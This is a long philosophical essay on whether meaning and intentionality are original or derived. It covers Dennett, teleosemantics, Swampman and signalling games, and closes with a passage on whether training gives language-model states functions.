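In his best-known argument, from 1980, Searle imagines a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers written Chinese questions by following rules for matching symbols. Readers outside find the answers sensible, but the person inside understands none of them. Saul Kripke, discussing Wittgenstein, voiced another thought that makes original intentionality attractive. When I add two numbers, I seem to know directly, without having to ask whoever designed me, that I mean addition and not some other operation that happens to have given the same answers so far.

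A comment on the blog post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, by Abram Demski, distinguishes "original" from "intrinsic" intentionality, terms that writers on this subject often use interchangeably. Intentionality is original if no other intentionality brought it about, and intrinsic if it does not depend on anyone's interpretation. Suppose a surgeon could wire into a patient's brain the belief that Lima is the capital of Peru. The belief's intentionality would not be original, because the surgeon's plans brought it about. But it could still be intrinsic, because the patient would go on believing it even if the surgeon died and nobody else knew.

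One could also hold that there is always a definite fact about what a thought means. Daniel Dennett, the most persistent critic of original intentionality, treated all of these claims as a single doctrine. They need to be assessed separately, because an argument against one may not refute the others.

### The coin detector

Dennett made his case in a 1987 essay that starts with a drinks machine containing a detector for US quarters. When the detector accepts a coin, it enters a state Dennett calls Q, which we can take to mean "here is a US quarter". Sometimes a worthless metal disc also puts it into state Q. We call that a mistake, but nothing inside the detector makes it one. The same mechanism would be a flawless detector of quarters-or-discs, and it counts as a quarter detector only because its makers and owners want quarters. Searle and Fodor would agree with this, since they think machines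 have only derived intentionality.

Now suppose the detector is moved to Panama. The quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 came from the same metal stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines cannot distinguish the two. Once the local Pepsi franchise-holder installs the detector to collect quarter-balboas, its state means "here is a quarter-balboa", even though nothing inside it has changed. A US quarter now triggers that state by mistake.

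Dennett is a gradualist and mentions a possible period of confusion when the detector is put to its new use, but for the first balboa he follows Ruth Millikan, a founder of teleosemantics, and gives a fairly definite criterion. If the franchise-holder picked the detector for its ability to recognise balboas, it correctly identifies them from the first coin. If it reached Panama by mistake, its first state there means nothing, and its later states mean "balboa" only once someone has noticed how useful it is.

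This criterion is sharp only when the choice it relies on is sharp, and people sometimes drift into using a thing for a new purpose. It also requires somebody who can plan ahead. Natural selection cannot pick a part for work that the part has never done, so the closest biological case is the detector that arrived by mistake. Like the first larva's receptor, it works before it has a function. Dennett mentions that Elliott Sober was similarly inclined to call the fins of *Stegosaurus* an adaptation not in the first animal they cooled, but only in later ones.

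By the end of the essay, Dennett loosens the criterion. He points out that the franchise-holder may be a fool, and that it is often better to ask what a thing is good at than what somebody chose it for. This is hard to reconcile with what he said about the first balboa, because a detector that arrived by mistake recognises balboas exactly as well as one chosen for the purpose.

Dennett's opponents could accept any of these verdicts about a drinks machine, but they disagree with him about people. Suppose Jones, who has seen many horses, goes to a distant planet whose "schmorses" look just like horses but are a different species. When he sees one, does he wrongly believe it is a horse, or rightly believe it is a schmorse? Dennett's opponents think there must be a fact about which belief Jones has, however hard it is to discover. Dennett thinks we should treat Jones and the detector the same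 way, and that the facts may not settle either case.

### The robot and its sleeping owner

To make this more plausible, Dennett asks us to imagine someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by sleeping in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. Nobody now alive can guard the capsule for that long, so the sleeper builds a robot to carry it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and sometimes bargain with other people's robots. It must also make its own plans, some of which may take a century. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its owner.

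If every artifact has only derived intentionality, this robot does not really plan or decide anything, because all its goals come from its job of protecting the sleeper. But Richard Dawkins describes humans in much the same way, as survival machines that natural selection built to preserve their genes. Our interests can diverge from those of our genes, just as the robot's plans can diverge from its owner's wishes. Dennett concludes that if the robot's intentionality is derived, so is ours. On his view, a shopping list in the head is no more intrinsically about milk than one on paper, and if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does.

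The example works well against the view that no artifact can really think, but less well against Dretske. He told Dennett that people might build a machine that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it from the start. On his view, the robot's states could come to have meanings of their own as it learned from its surroundings.

Dretske wanted a standard of error that did not come from anyone's purposes, and he thought learning could provide one by giving an internal state a definite function. A doorbell's standard of error does come from people's purposes. When a short circuit makes the bell ring, the ring does not show that anyone is at the door, and it is a false alarm only because people installed the bell to announce visitors.

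Fodor objected that Dretske's account needs a sharp line between the period of learning, when a state has no settled meaning and so cannot be wrong, and the period afterwards, when it can, but nothing marks the end of learning. Dennett added that if trial and error can give a state its meaning within one life, natural selection could do the same over many generations. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, pushes the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to, and this behaviour has an obvious purpose. Dretske accepted that, on his account, there are no innate beliefs. Fodor's objection is less damaging than it looks, because a state's function can become established gradually, as a custom does. Dretske does have to give up the idea that errors become possible at a definite moment.

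### Can natural selection be a source of meaning?

Unlike the sleeper, natural selection has no intentions, which gives defenders of original intentionality a simple reply to Dennett. Intentionality is derived only if it came from something that already had it. If natural selection has none, then the intentionality it produced in human thoughts is original.

Dennett therefore needs natural selection to have some intentionality, although he insists that it has no foresight and represents nothing. He points out that selection favoured hearts for pumping and not for thumping, though they do both. Statements about what people want are selective in the same way. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but not his mother, though they were the same person. Dennett takes this to show that selection in effect recognises reasons.

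But the effects of ordinary causes also depend on some of their properties and not others. A bridge may collapse because a lorry weighs 40 tonnes and not because it is red, but this doesn't mean the bridge recognises reasons. The difference between the heart's pumping and its thumping seems to be of this kind, since pumping kept animals alive and thumping did not. Dennett's robot shows that human minds have a history rather like that of a designed machine, but not that human meaning is derived.

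The philosopher Alex Rosenberg shares Dennett's Darwinism but disagreed with him about purpose in an exchange of letters, which Ammann (2021) summarises in *On the nature of purpose*. Rosenberg could see how people turn noises into symbols, but not how natural selection could have done anything similar before there were people. He concluded that purposes are an illusion that science should do without. Dennett answered that natural selection never represented any reasons and did not need to. Bears have a good reason to hibernate, but neither they nor anything else had to think of it. In his view, reasons became causes in their own right only when people could represent them, for instance by telling a child why to eat fruit. Dennett thought that only humans do this, while Ammann suspects that some other animals do something like it and that the ability comes in degrees.

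This position is better than the one about derived intentionality because it lets meaning come from a process that has none. But it doesn't explain how a process that represents nothing produces a creature that represents things.

### Does Dennett leave any fact about what a thought means?

Even if human meaning is original, it may be less definite than it seems. Dennett imagines a people who say "glug" when they come across the explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor then shows them acetylene, a different gas made of the same two elements, and they call that "glug" too. They are wrong if "glug" means methane, but right if it means any gas of this general kind. They know no chemistry, and nothing they have said or done supports either answer. Dennett thinks there is no further fact about the word's meaning for them or us to find out.

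That seems right about "glug", which is much like the old word for whale oil that Papineau described. But one unsettled case does not make all meaning unsettled. Whatever "glug" means, it does not mean "cow", and most of what people think may be definite enough.

Dennett later gave a reason to expect this, the *cryptographer's constraint*. It is hard to compose even a small crossword with two complete and equally good solutions. It would be far harder to produce two translation programs that handled everything people have ever said equally well but assigned different meanings to it. So anyone who finds one reasonable way to decipher a long message has almost certainly found the only one.

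This answers the fear that on Dennett's view a thought could mean anything. But the constraint gets weaker as the body of evidence gets smaller. A whole language contains millions of sentences that have to fit together, while the coin detector has only one state that matters, and two readings fit it perfectly well. So if Dennett is right, meaning should become more definite as an animal's or a person's thoughts become richer and more connected. Someone like Kripke will still reply that I know what I mean by "plus" without deciphering anything, and the constraint does not explain that.

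### How teleosemantics stops the regress

Teleosemanticists share Dennett's interest in natural selection, but most of them want more determinate facts about meaning than he does. They also need to avoid his metaphors about what "Mother Nature" wants. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a theory of original intentionality would be circular if the functions it relied on depended on anyone's intentions.

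Papineau's version distinguishes a *producer*, which makes a signal, from a *consumer*, which responds to it. Vervet monkeys in Kenya have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the leopard call run into trees, those that hear the eagle call look up, and those that hear the snake call look down. In general terms:

1. The consumer responds to a signal R with behaviour B.
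2. The consumer has the function of achieving some end E.
3. R represents C, where C is the condition that ensures that B achieves E.

Looking up helps a monkey survive if an eagle is overhead, so the call means that there is an eagle. It would still mean this even if most eagle calls were false alarms set off by clouds or aeroplanes. A needless glance does little harm, and a part can have a function that it seldom performs. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, for example, although most never do.

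The regress stops because the monkey that hears the call interprets it by looking up. It need not also think about what the call means, so there is no further thought whose meaning we have to explain. The function of looking up comes from selection, which needs no thoughts either. Some teleosemanticists say humans have original intentionality, even though they trace all purposes back to natural selection. Demski finds this baffling, but on their theory natural selection supplies functions and contains no meanings, so the first meanings it produces are original.

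Suppose the light-sensitive cell's change of state at dusk makes the animal rise to the surface, and selection favoured this because food is plentiful there at night. Then the state represents nightfall, and an animal that rises because it has drifted into deep water has made an error. If selection had favoured rising because it returns animals from the depths, the same state would represent depth. If the change has no effect on what the animal does, the state does not represent anything.

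It is less clear that the theory always gives one answer. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are insects. Karen Neander thought the brain state that triggers the snap represents something small, dark and moving, because those are the features the frog's eyes respond to. Millikan's theory implies that the state represents frog food, because snapping helps the frog only when it gets food. In 2003 Papineau thought there was no single answer, since catching an insect, swallowing it and digesting it were all reasons why selection favoured the state. He later decided that it represents a flying insect, because the system that controls the tongue has done its job once it has caught one. If the frog then fails to digest the insect, some other system has failed.

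Paul Pietroski devised a harder case. Imaginary creatures called kimu evolve a liking for red things, which leads them up hills at dawn to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from snorf, predators that hunt in the valleys at that hour. Papineau's rule implies that a kimu seeing red is in a state that represents safety from snorf, even if it has never noticed a snorf. Papineau accepts this if the state does nothing except send the kimu uphill. But he says the state might represent redness if the kimu also used their sense of red to find apples and avoid blood. This answer is reasonable and fits the suggestion that richer systems have more definite meanings, but these disputes show that appealing to selection does not settle every question Dennett left open.

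The theory also has to cover thoughts that nobody has had before. Papineau doubts that anyone had thought that old tables make good toothpicks until he wrote it down, so selection cannot have favoured that thought. He compares such thoughts to the dance by which a honeybee shows other bees where to find nectar. A dance may indicate a direction and distance that no earlier dance has indicated, but selection has favoured the system that matches dances to places. In the same way, a new thought could get its meaning from a system that builds thoughts out of familiar concepts.

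### Swampman

If meaning depends on past selection, something with no past should have no thoughts. The usual test is the Swampman story in Donald Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind*. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices the difference.

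Davidson says that Swampman cannot recognise anyone, because he has never met anyone, and does not mean anything by the sounds he makes. This follows from Davidson's view that a person's words get their meaning partly from how the person learned them. Davidson adds that Swampman could come to think once he had acquired the right history of dealings with the world. The problem is wider for teleosemanticists, who already have to deny that Swampman's organs have functions. It now seems that none of his brain states can mean anything either, because selection never favoured them.

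Most people find this hard to believe, with good reason. Papineau himself says we need the idea of representation mainly to explain success. If I believe there are lobsters in a bay, I will put my traps there, and if my belief is true, I will catch lobsters. The same explanation seems to work for Swampman. Consciousness adds to the difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think experience depends only on the present state of the body. If so, Swampman can have an experience of red, and it will presumably seem to him that something is red, which sounds like a state that is about something. Neander and Papineau reply that a being could be conscious without having states that are about anything, while Dretske denied that experience depends only on the body's present state.

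Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman has no thoughts and argue that our intuition otherwise is mistaken. In real life, nothing as intricate as an eye or a brain arises without selection or a designer, so we are used to inferring functions from appearances, and this habit misleads us about Swampman, a case that never happens. They compare meaning to water, which had to be H₂O even when people found it natural to suppose otherwise.

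In 2016, Papineau preferred to say that the intuition may be right but does not matter. On this view, teleosemantics is a theory about what representation consists of in the actual world, where every creature that represents anything has a history of selection. An imaginary Swampman does not refute it, just as an imaginary liquid does not refute chemistry. Papineau admits that a real Swampman would. Critics have therefore looked for real cases that resemble Swampman, and a useful new mutation, like that of the first light-sensitive larva, comes close.

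Peter Schulte pointed out a weakness in the comparison with water. The structure of H₂O explains why water boils and freezes as it does, but a history of selection does not explain in this way why a person behaves as they do now, since Swampman would behave identically without one. Papineau has since replied that an essence can explain why certain features keep occurring together, even if it does not explain each case from the inside. Many unrelated animals have evolved systems that track the same object from different angles and improve with learning, and selection explains why those features occur together. He now agrees with Millikan and Neander that Swampman would not represent anything.

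This is a good reason to treat representation as a natural kind with a historical essence, but a weaker reason to deny thoughts to Swampman, who would have all of those features. Papineau also compares representations to watches, which we understand by asking what their makers intended. But if a perfect watch formed in a swamp, whoever found it could still use it to tell the time, whether or not they called it a watch.

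### History or structure

Demski treats the disagreement as a choice between two senses of "optimised". In his version of teleosemantics, a thing means whatever it has been optimised to reflect, as a surveyor corrects a map until it matches the coast. A thing is *historically optimised* if a person, natural selection or some other process actually shaped it. It is *structurally optimised* if we can predict it well by assuming it serves some end, whatever its past. For example, we can predict many of a chess master's moves by assuming they are good ones, without knowing how the master learned to play. Swampman's thoughts are structurally but not historically optimised.

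If structure alone is enough for meaning, a random pattern in a gas can mean something. The universe contains so much moving gas that somewhere the atoms will briefly spell out "1+1=2". One could object that the hypothesis of random motion predicts the gas much better than the hypothesis of a message does. Demski doubts that this helps, because the message hypothesis predicts the atoms very well in that one patch at that one moment. A commenter on the post suggests also requiring a working producer and consumer, which Swampman has and the gas lacks. But the commenter concedes that without a history it may be unclear which of several consumers a state is for.

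Counting only history avoids the problem of the gas but denies Swampman any thoughts at the start. Demski thinks this need not last, because Swampman's brain will begin to correct his thoughts as soon as he looks around, while the message in the gas falls apart at once. On this view, he would start to mean things within minutes or hours, and there need not be an exact moment when he began. A historical view also seems to bring back the regress, since each optimiser may itself need to have been optimised by something earlier. For instance, people designed the training of language models, and evolution produced people.

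Demski leaves the choice open, but he suggests the regress does not arise on the structural view. A process that slightly resembles optimisation can begin by chance, and it may select for others that resemble optimisation more closely, so "purpose can arise by increments". He suspects the contrast between original and derived intentionality is a distraction.

The suggestion about increments is a good one, and it does not depend on the structural view. A thing can get its meaning from something with less meaning, just as the chain of teachers who passed on French leads back to people who spoke Latin. The regress looked unstoppable because this seemed impossible. Selection can begin to favour a link between a signal and a response when the link is weak and unreliable, and strengthen it over thousands of generations. The structural view can in fact do without increments, since it allows a bolt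 of lightning to produce a complete thinker in an instant. The historical view rules this out because it holds that thinking requires a past.

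## What lies between a simple signal and a thought?

A change in a cell at dusk may represent nightfall and send a larva up to feed, but it is far simpler than a belief that night is falling. Donald Davidson, who invented Swampman, accepted that thought had developed from something simpler, both in our species and in each child, but he doubted that anyone could describe the stages in between. In "The Emergence of Thought", he wrote that we have many vocabularies for mindless nature and another for thought and intentional action, but "what we lack is a way of describing what is in between".

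### Why half a belief is hard to describe

Davidson's reasons are clearest in his discussion of a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog misses this and barks up at the oak. Malcolm said the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson asked whether the dog also thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, which is the same tree. In a person these would be two different beliefs, and we could ask which one the person had. It is hard to see what would settle the question for a dog. It is also unclear whether a dog can think of anything as a tree, if that requires general beliefs such as that trees grow and need water.

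Davidson relied on *holism*, the view that a belief is the belief it is partly because of its connections to many others, so nobody could have just one. He extended this to desires and intentions and concluded that beliefs, desires and intentions must have emerged together. He also thought that a believer must understand that beliefs can be mistaken. As Hutto and Satne explain in *Demystifying Davidson* (2017), he argued that this requires a concept of belief, which a creature can acquire only by learning to interpret what others say.

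This makes a half-belief hard to state. Someone who is 50% sure that there is a cat in the tree is not an example of one, because they fully understand what cats and trees are. If we say that an animal half-believes there is a cat in the tree, we credit it with too much understanding by using the words "cat" and "tree". If we describe its nerve cells instead, we leave out belief.

Holism does not show that thought appeared suddenly, though. Davidson said that a person needs no fixed list of beliefs to think about trees, and he allowed for borderline cases. A child could therefore pick up beliefs about trees a few at a time, with no particular belief completing the set.

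The argument about language is weaker. *Is Thought without Language Possible?* (2005) identifies the argument's weakest premise as being that the concept of belief requires language, since Davidson admitted he could show only that language is one way to get the concept. The difficulty of saying what the dog thinks may also come from us rather than from the dog. Hutto and Satne quote the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who says that our having to describe animal thoughts in adult human terms "is our problem, not theirs".

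Even so, Davidson was right that we need better descriptions of the middle ground. *Davidson's Challenge*, a set of lecture slides on the origins of mind, concludes that describing it will take new conceptual tools. One such tool comes from game theory.

### A code that nobody designed

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game in which one player sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and the other sees only the signal and acts. Lewis assumed that both players were rational and could already think. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, asked whether much simpler players could develop a code from a random start.

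The Philosophers' Magazine sets the game in colonial Boston, where Robert Newman, a church sexton, can see whether British troops are about to invade by land or by sea. Suppose he can hang up one lantern or two, but neither signal means anything yet. The colonists see only the lanterns and must prepare for one kind of invasion. The players learn with urns of balls:

1. A coin toss decides whether the troops come by land or by sea.
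2. The sexton has one urn for land and one for sea, each starting with a ball marked "one lantern" and a ball marked "two lanterns". He draws from the urn that matches what he sees, and sends that signal.
3. The colonists have one urn for each signal, each starting with a ball marked "land" and a ball marked "sea". They draw from the urn that matches the lanterns, and prepare accordingly.
4. Everyone puts the balls back. If the colonists prepared correctly, each side also adds another ball of the kind it drew.

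At first the colonists are right half the time. Suppose that on the first night the troops come by sea, the sexton shows one lantern and the colonists prepare for the sea, both by chance. The sexton's chance of showing one lantern before the next sea invasion rises to two-thirds, and so does the colonists' chance of preparing for the sea when they see one lantern. Their overall chance of success rises only from 50% to about 51%, because they are now more likely to succeed against a sea invasion (61%) but less likely against a land invasion (42%).

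In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved that if the game is repeated forever, the success rate approaches 100% with probability 1. In Longfellow's poem about Paul Revere, the code is one lantern for land and two for sea, but players in the model are equally likely to settle on the reverse. They could in principle keep ignoring the invasions and the lanterns, but that state is unstable because chance successes make one code slightly more likely and further successes reinforce it.

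We can also measure how much a signal reveals. LaCroix (2022), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, gives the standard formula, which compares the probability of each state when the signal appears with its probability beforehand:

information = Σ P(state | signal) × log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)]

Land and sea each have a probability of 0.5 beforehand, so the information in one lantern depends on how reliably it goes with a sea invasion:

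| Chance of a sea invasion, given one lantern | Calculation | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × log₂ 1 + 0.5 × log₂ 1 | 0 bits |
| 75% | 0.75 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.5 | about 0.19 bits |
| 100% | 1 × log₂ 2 | 1 bit |

A signal halfway between chance and perfect reliability therefore carries less than a fifth of the maximum information.

Information has an exact starting point in this model. After the first success described above, the chance of a sea invasion given one lantern is 4/7, and the signal carries about 0.015 bits. But if the next success pairs one lantern with a land invasion, the information falls back to zero, so it would be odd to call the first moment with any information the start of a code. There is no last step either, because the balls for the wrong signals never leave the urns and the code never becomes quite perfect.

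### What the model leaves out

The game is unusually easy. Barrett (2006) found in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* that with more than two states, the players can get stuck with an imperfect code, such as one that uses the same signal for two states. This is more likely when some states occur more often than others. If nine invasions in ten came by sea, the colonists would do well by always preparing for a sea invasion, and would have little reason to watch the lanterns.

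Information is also not enough for communication. Skyrms points out that a signal can carry as much information as possible even if the receiver always does the wrong thing. If one lantern always meant a sea invasion and the colonists always responded by guarding the roads, the lantern would perfectly predict both the invasion and their response, but the colonists would lose every time.

Error is harder to account for. Suppose that when the sexton shows one lantern, the troops come by sea 75% of the time, but tonight he shows one lantern and they come by land. Skyrms calls this misinformation, because the signal lowered the probability of what happened. But if one lantern means "probably sea, with a 25% chance of land", it is not clear that anything was false. On Skyrms's account, a signal has ordinary true-or-false content only if it reduces the probability of some state to zero. If one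 lantern rules out a land invasion, it is never shown before one, so it can never be false. LaCroix attributes this objection to the philosopher Jonathan Birch.

In *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, Godfrey-Smith (2012) suggests treating the signal as an estimate and measuring its distance from the truth. At 75% reliability, one lantern is about 0.4 bits from the truth if the troops come by sea and 2 bits if they come by land. This measure allows for degrees of inaccuracy, but it still doesn't identify any signal as a mistake.

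A better solution is to ask which uses of a signal keep the practice going. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of fireflies that imitate another species' mating signal and eat the males that respond. If most such signals came from predators, males would stop responding. The honest uses therefore keep the signal going, and the predators' uses are deceptive. With the lanterns, failures add no balls, so the players' habits depend entirely on their successes. If most of the successes with one lantern came before sea invasions, then one lantern means "sea", and tonight's signal was false. This standard is the same kind that teleosemantics uses, and it can have borderline cases, since "most" might be only just over half.

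A signal's history also helps to distinguish a false signal from a vague one. Skyrms describes a game with three equally likely states and conflicting interests, in which the sender gains by using the same signal for states 1 and 2. In state 1, this signal raises the probability of state 2 from one-third to one-half, so Skyrms counts it as a half-truth and as deception. Godfrey-Smith replies that the signal just means "state 1 or state 2", which is true. Godfrey-Smith seems right, because both uses help to maintain the signal.

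The simplest signals also have no meaningful parts. Someone who can think that the cat is in the garden and that the dog is in the house can also think that the dog is in the garden. LaCroix shows that combining signals does not by itself produce this ability. Suppose a second sexton signals whether the invasion will come by day or by night, and the colonists learn what to do about each pair of signals. If the second sexton then replaces one signal with a new one, the colonists should still be able to tell from the first sexton's signal whether to expect a land or sea invasion. But they have a separate urn for each pair, so they treat any pair containing the new signal as entirely new and act at random. The pair gives them no information about what to do, although the first sexton's signal should provide 1 bit.

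Slightly different learners can do better. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes a model by Michael Franke in which success with one signal also reinforces the use of similar signals. These learners are still very simple, but they develop stable codes in which the order of the parts matters. This is some evidence that understanding parts could arise gradually.

### From signals to beliefs

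One lantern could mean that the troops are coming by sea or that the colonists should guard the harbour, and nothing in this game separates the two meanings. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, proposed that some representations describe and direct at once, and named them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. She explained the difference between describing and directing with a grocery list. When a shopper uses the list to decide what to buy, it is *directive*, and the contents of the bag are supposed to match it. When someone uses the same list as an inventory of the bag, it is *descriptive*, and it is wrong if it does not match the contents.

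A pushmi-pullyu representation is a plausible first stage after mere cause and effect. The larva's state at dusk both describes nightfall and directs the larva to rise. It is less than a belief because the larva cannot use the information for anything else, whereas people who believe that night is falling can go out, go to bed or do nothing, depending on what they want.

The next stage would be a representation that is not tied to a particular action. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without finding any food. When food appeared at the end on the eleventh day, the rats soon made as few errors as rats that had found food there from the start. They had apparently learned the layout before they had any use for it. Tolman later proposed that rats have something like a map.

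A map can guide journeys that its owner has never made, and it can be right about one place and wrong about another. Comparing a mind between the larva's and ours to a map lets us describe it without attributing too much to it in a sentence. A rat could represent food as being in a certain place without having our concept of food, much as a dot on a map can mark a town without implying anything about local government. But ordinary maps are bad at representing some things that are easy to express in sentences, such as that the food is either here or there, or that it will be here only if it rains.

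Beliefs that are open to reasons would come later still. A rat that finds an empty food tray can update its map, but a person can also ask whether a map is reliable, notice that two beliefs conflict, and give up one of them because of an argument. Davidson's requirement that a believer grasp the possibility of error fits this stage but seems too demanding for the earlier ones, because a map can be wrong even if the animal using it has no concept of being wrong.

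Putting stages in order does not explain how a lineage gets from one to the next. Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett’s Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, compares two early attempts to explain this. Darwin thought that evolution had only to strengthen existing abilities, such as memory and attention, to turn an ape's mind into a human one. The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan instead distinguished instinct, intelligence and reason as separate levels. Clatterbuck objects that Darwin's view makes human abilities look too easy to evolve, since it leaves unexplained why other species did not develop them too. On Morgan's view, if a single mutation produced reason, it must have had an implausibly large effect, but if many changes did, the levels look less distinct.

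Clatterbuck sees a possible solution in major evolutionary transitions, in which things that evolved separately come together. The first complex cells, for example, arose when one microbe came to live inside another. Such a union can have large effects even if its components evolved slowly. This idea might also weaken Davidson's argument that beliefs, desires and intentions had to emerge together, because their forerunners could have been useful separately before they combined into a single system.

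But Clatterbuck found no explanation in Dennett's account of how animals that test actions in their heads evolved from those that learn only by trial and error, or of what selects the best imagined action when the animal has not yet tried any of them.

### Those who still draw a line

Some philosophers accept much of this story but think that one of the steps introduced something new. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think this step was public language. They hold that animals and infants can be directed at things without representing them in a way that could be true or false. On this view, Malcolm's dog is directed at the cat and the tree, but there is no further question of what exactly it believes about them. The dog lacks *content*, which people acquire by taking part in practices with shared standards for correcting what others say.

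Hutto and Satne use this idea to answer Davidson. If a mind can be directed at the world without content, we can describe a dog's mind without having to choose the right words for its beliefs. They see this directedness as the foundation on which people built language and eventually, through language, content, rather than as half a thought.

Olivia Sultanescu objects that this only moves the gap, since we still need to know how directedness without content led to content. Hutto and Satne reply that a critic could repeat this complaint about any intermediate step, however small, as in Zeno's paradoxes. This is a fair reply, but someone who thinks that content itself arose gradually could use it just as well. The practice of correcting one another probably arose gradually too. Dorit Bar-On suggests that animals' expressive behaviour could be a natural intermediate stage. A growl, for instance,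 can show both that a dog is angry and whom it is angry with.

A gradualist can also question whether the dog really lacks content. The dog is barking up the wrong tree, and the obvious explanation is that it is wrong about where the cat is. Perhaps no English sentence captures exactly what the dog gets wrong, but this could mean that its content is coarser than ours. Hutto and Satne would answer that the dog's behaviour does not justify attributing any particular content to it. A map-like representation seems to avoid this problem, because it could misplace the cat without specifying whether the dog thinks of it as a cat.

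Tyler Burge draws the line much earlier, at *perceptual constancy*. When a friend walks away, their image on your retina shrinks, but they don't seem to get smaller. Your visual system has distinguished a change in the image from a change in the world. Burge argued in 2010 that representation begins with abilities like this, which he attributed to many animals, including some insects and spiders. An animal that swims towards light merely because one side of its body receives more of it registers a stimulus but does not represent anything. Burge also rejected attempts to explain accuracy in terms of biological function, because selection favours useful responses. A nervous animal that flees from shadows may do very well even though it is nearly always wrong.

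The larva's light-sensitive cell falls short of Burge's line because it responds in the same way to nightfall and to deep water. Suppose the larva also had cells that sense pressure, which increases with depth, and that these cells reduced its response to darkness when the pressure was high. It would then respond to nightfall itself across a range of depths, which is a simple kind of constancy. A correction that worked over only a few centimetres could still be slightly useful, so selection could improve it gradually. Burge could reply that even a weak constancy differs in kind from none. That may be true, but it would still be hard to say how good the correction must be to count as constancy.

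In *biosemiotics*, the study of signs in living things, many researchers put the boundary earlier still. Thomas Sebeok argued that signs are as old as life, which would place the first ones in the first cells. Bacteria, for example, release molecules into their surroundings and change their behaviour when enough build up, which normally happens when many other bacteria are nearby. A thermometer also responds to its surroundings, but nothing can go well or badly for it. On this view, a sign needs an interpreter with something at stake, so the thermometer falls below the boundary.

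Other biosemioticians, including Kalevi Kull, prefer the term "threshold zone" because the change probably took several steps. They therefore accept most of the gradualist's position. If a proto-cell only partly maintained itself, it may have had only a partial stake in how it responded to a chemical. The idea also leaves much unexplained above the zone, where it places both bacteria and humans.

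These boundaries can all hold, because having something at stake, keeping track of the world as sensory input changes, and making claims that others can correct are different abilities, and each could have arisen gradually at a different time. Part of the dispute is about which of them should be called meaning. But Burge and Hutto also disagree about whether a bee that misjudges its distance from a flower is wrong about the world or has only failed to land.

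## Do the internal states of language models have functions and meanings?

The developers of a language model can save a copy of it at every stage of training, whereas nobody watched the first larva's descendants come to rely on light. If a complete record of gradual change were enough to determine when functions and meanings begin, we should be able to determine it for language models.

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Given some text, it calculates a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each *token*, which may be part of a word). In *pre-training*, a program feeds the model text that people have written, compares the model's probabilities with the word that comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. Developers then usually tune the model on feedback about its answers. In one common method, people compare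 pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which they prefer, and its scores guide further changes to the weights. Developers also tune models on mathematics and programming tasks, where a computer can check the answers.

As a language model processes text, its artificial neurons take on patterns of activity, which are its internal states. The model's weights determine which pattern each text produces. Some philosophers think that training gives certain states functions, much as selection gave the larva's receptor its function, and that these functions can give the states meaning.

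### Is training a form of selection?

For Neander and Millikan, functions come from selection among things that reproduce or get copied. The usual training method, *gradient descent*, changes a single network. If *s* stands for all the weights and *L* for the *loss*, a measure of how bad the model's predictions are, each step is:

s → s − η∇L

Here ∇L is how quickly the loss would rise as each weight rises, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Suppose a model has only one weight, *w*, which starts at 0, and the loss is (w − 2)². The slope is 2(w − 2), or −4 at the start. With η = 0.1, the weight moves to 0.4, then to 0.72, covering a fifth of the remaining distance to 2 at every step. The program never tries alternative values of the weight, so none are eliminated by competition.

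Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection can happen without copies or a population if a thing varies at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as those just before it. Arthur adapts an example from Dawkins, a lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Spinning every wheel once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to produce a particular phrase, but leaving each wheel alone once it showed the right letter would reduce this to about ten minutes, with only one lock. Arthur thinks gradient descent is similar because each step uses a random sample of the training text, so the weights vary, and they change quickly when they are far from good values but slowly when they are close.

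Arthur considers the objection that the changes are not random because the slope of the loss steers them. He replies that animal breeders also steer variation. The comparison is imperfect, since a breeder has to wait for a useful variant to appear, whereas gradient descent calculates a useful change directly. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) instead locates the variation in the random weights with which training starts. Gradient descent then strengthens the patterns that reduce error and weakens the others.

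Garson holds that a thing can gain a function by outlasting its rivals, but only if it belongs to a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Without this condition, the hardness of stones on a beach would have the function of resisting erosion, because hard stones outlast soft ones. Critics replied that stones in a rock tumbler meet this condition, since they grind one another down, but still have no functions. Patterns of weights in a network compete in a way, because once one pattern predicts a word well, less error is left for another to correct. But it is hard to count these patterns or say where one ends and the next begins.

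Internal states could also have what Millikan calls *derived* functions. A mechanism whose function is to make things for some job can pass a function on to what it makes, even if the product is the only one of its kind. Engineers have copied and kept training programs because the programs produce networks that predict well, so a network's states could inherit functions from the program that trained it.

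Whether training counts as "selection" may matter less than whether it explains why a model has the states it does. In training, the size and direction of each change to a weight depend on how that weight affects the model's predictions. What a state does therefore helps to explain why the model has it, as sensing light explains why the larva's descendants have their receptors. We can also still distinguish functions from side effects. Some patterns may arise only because they share weights with useful ones, just as a heart's thumping is a side effect of its pumping.

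### Probable words and true answers

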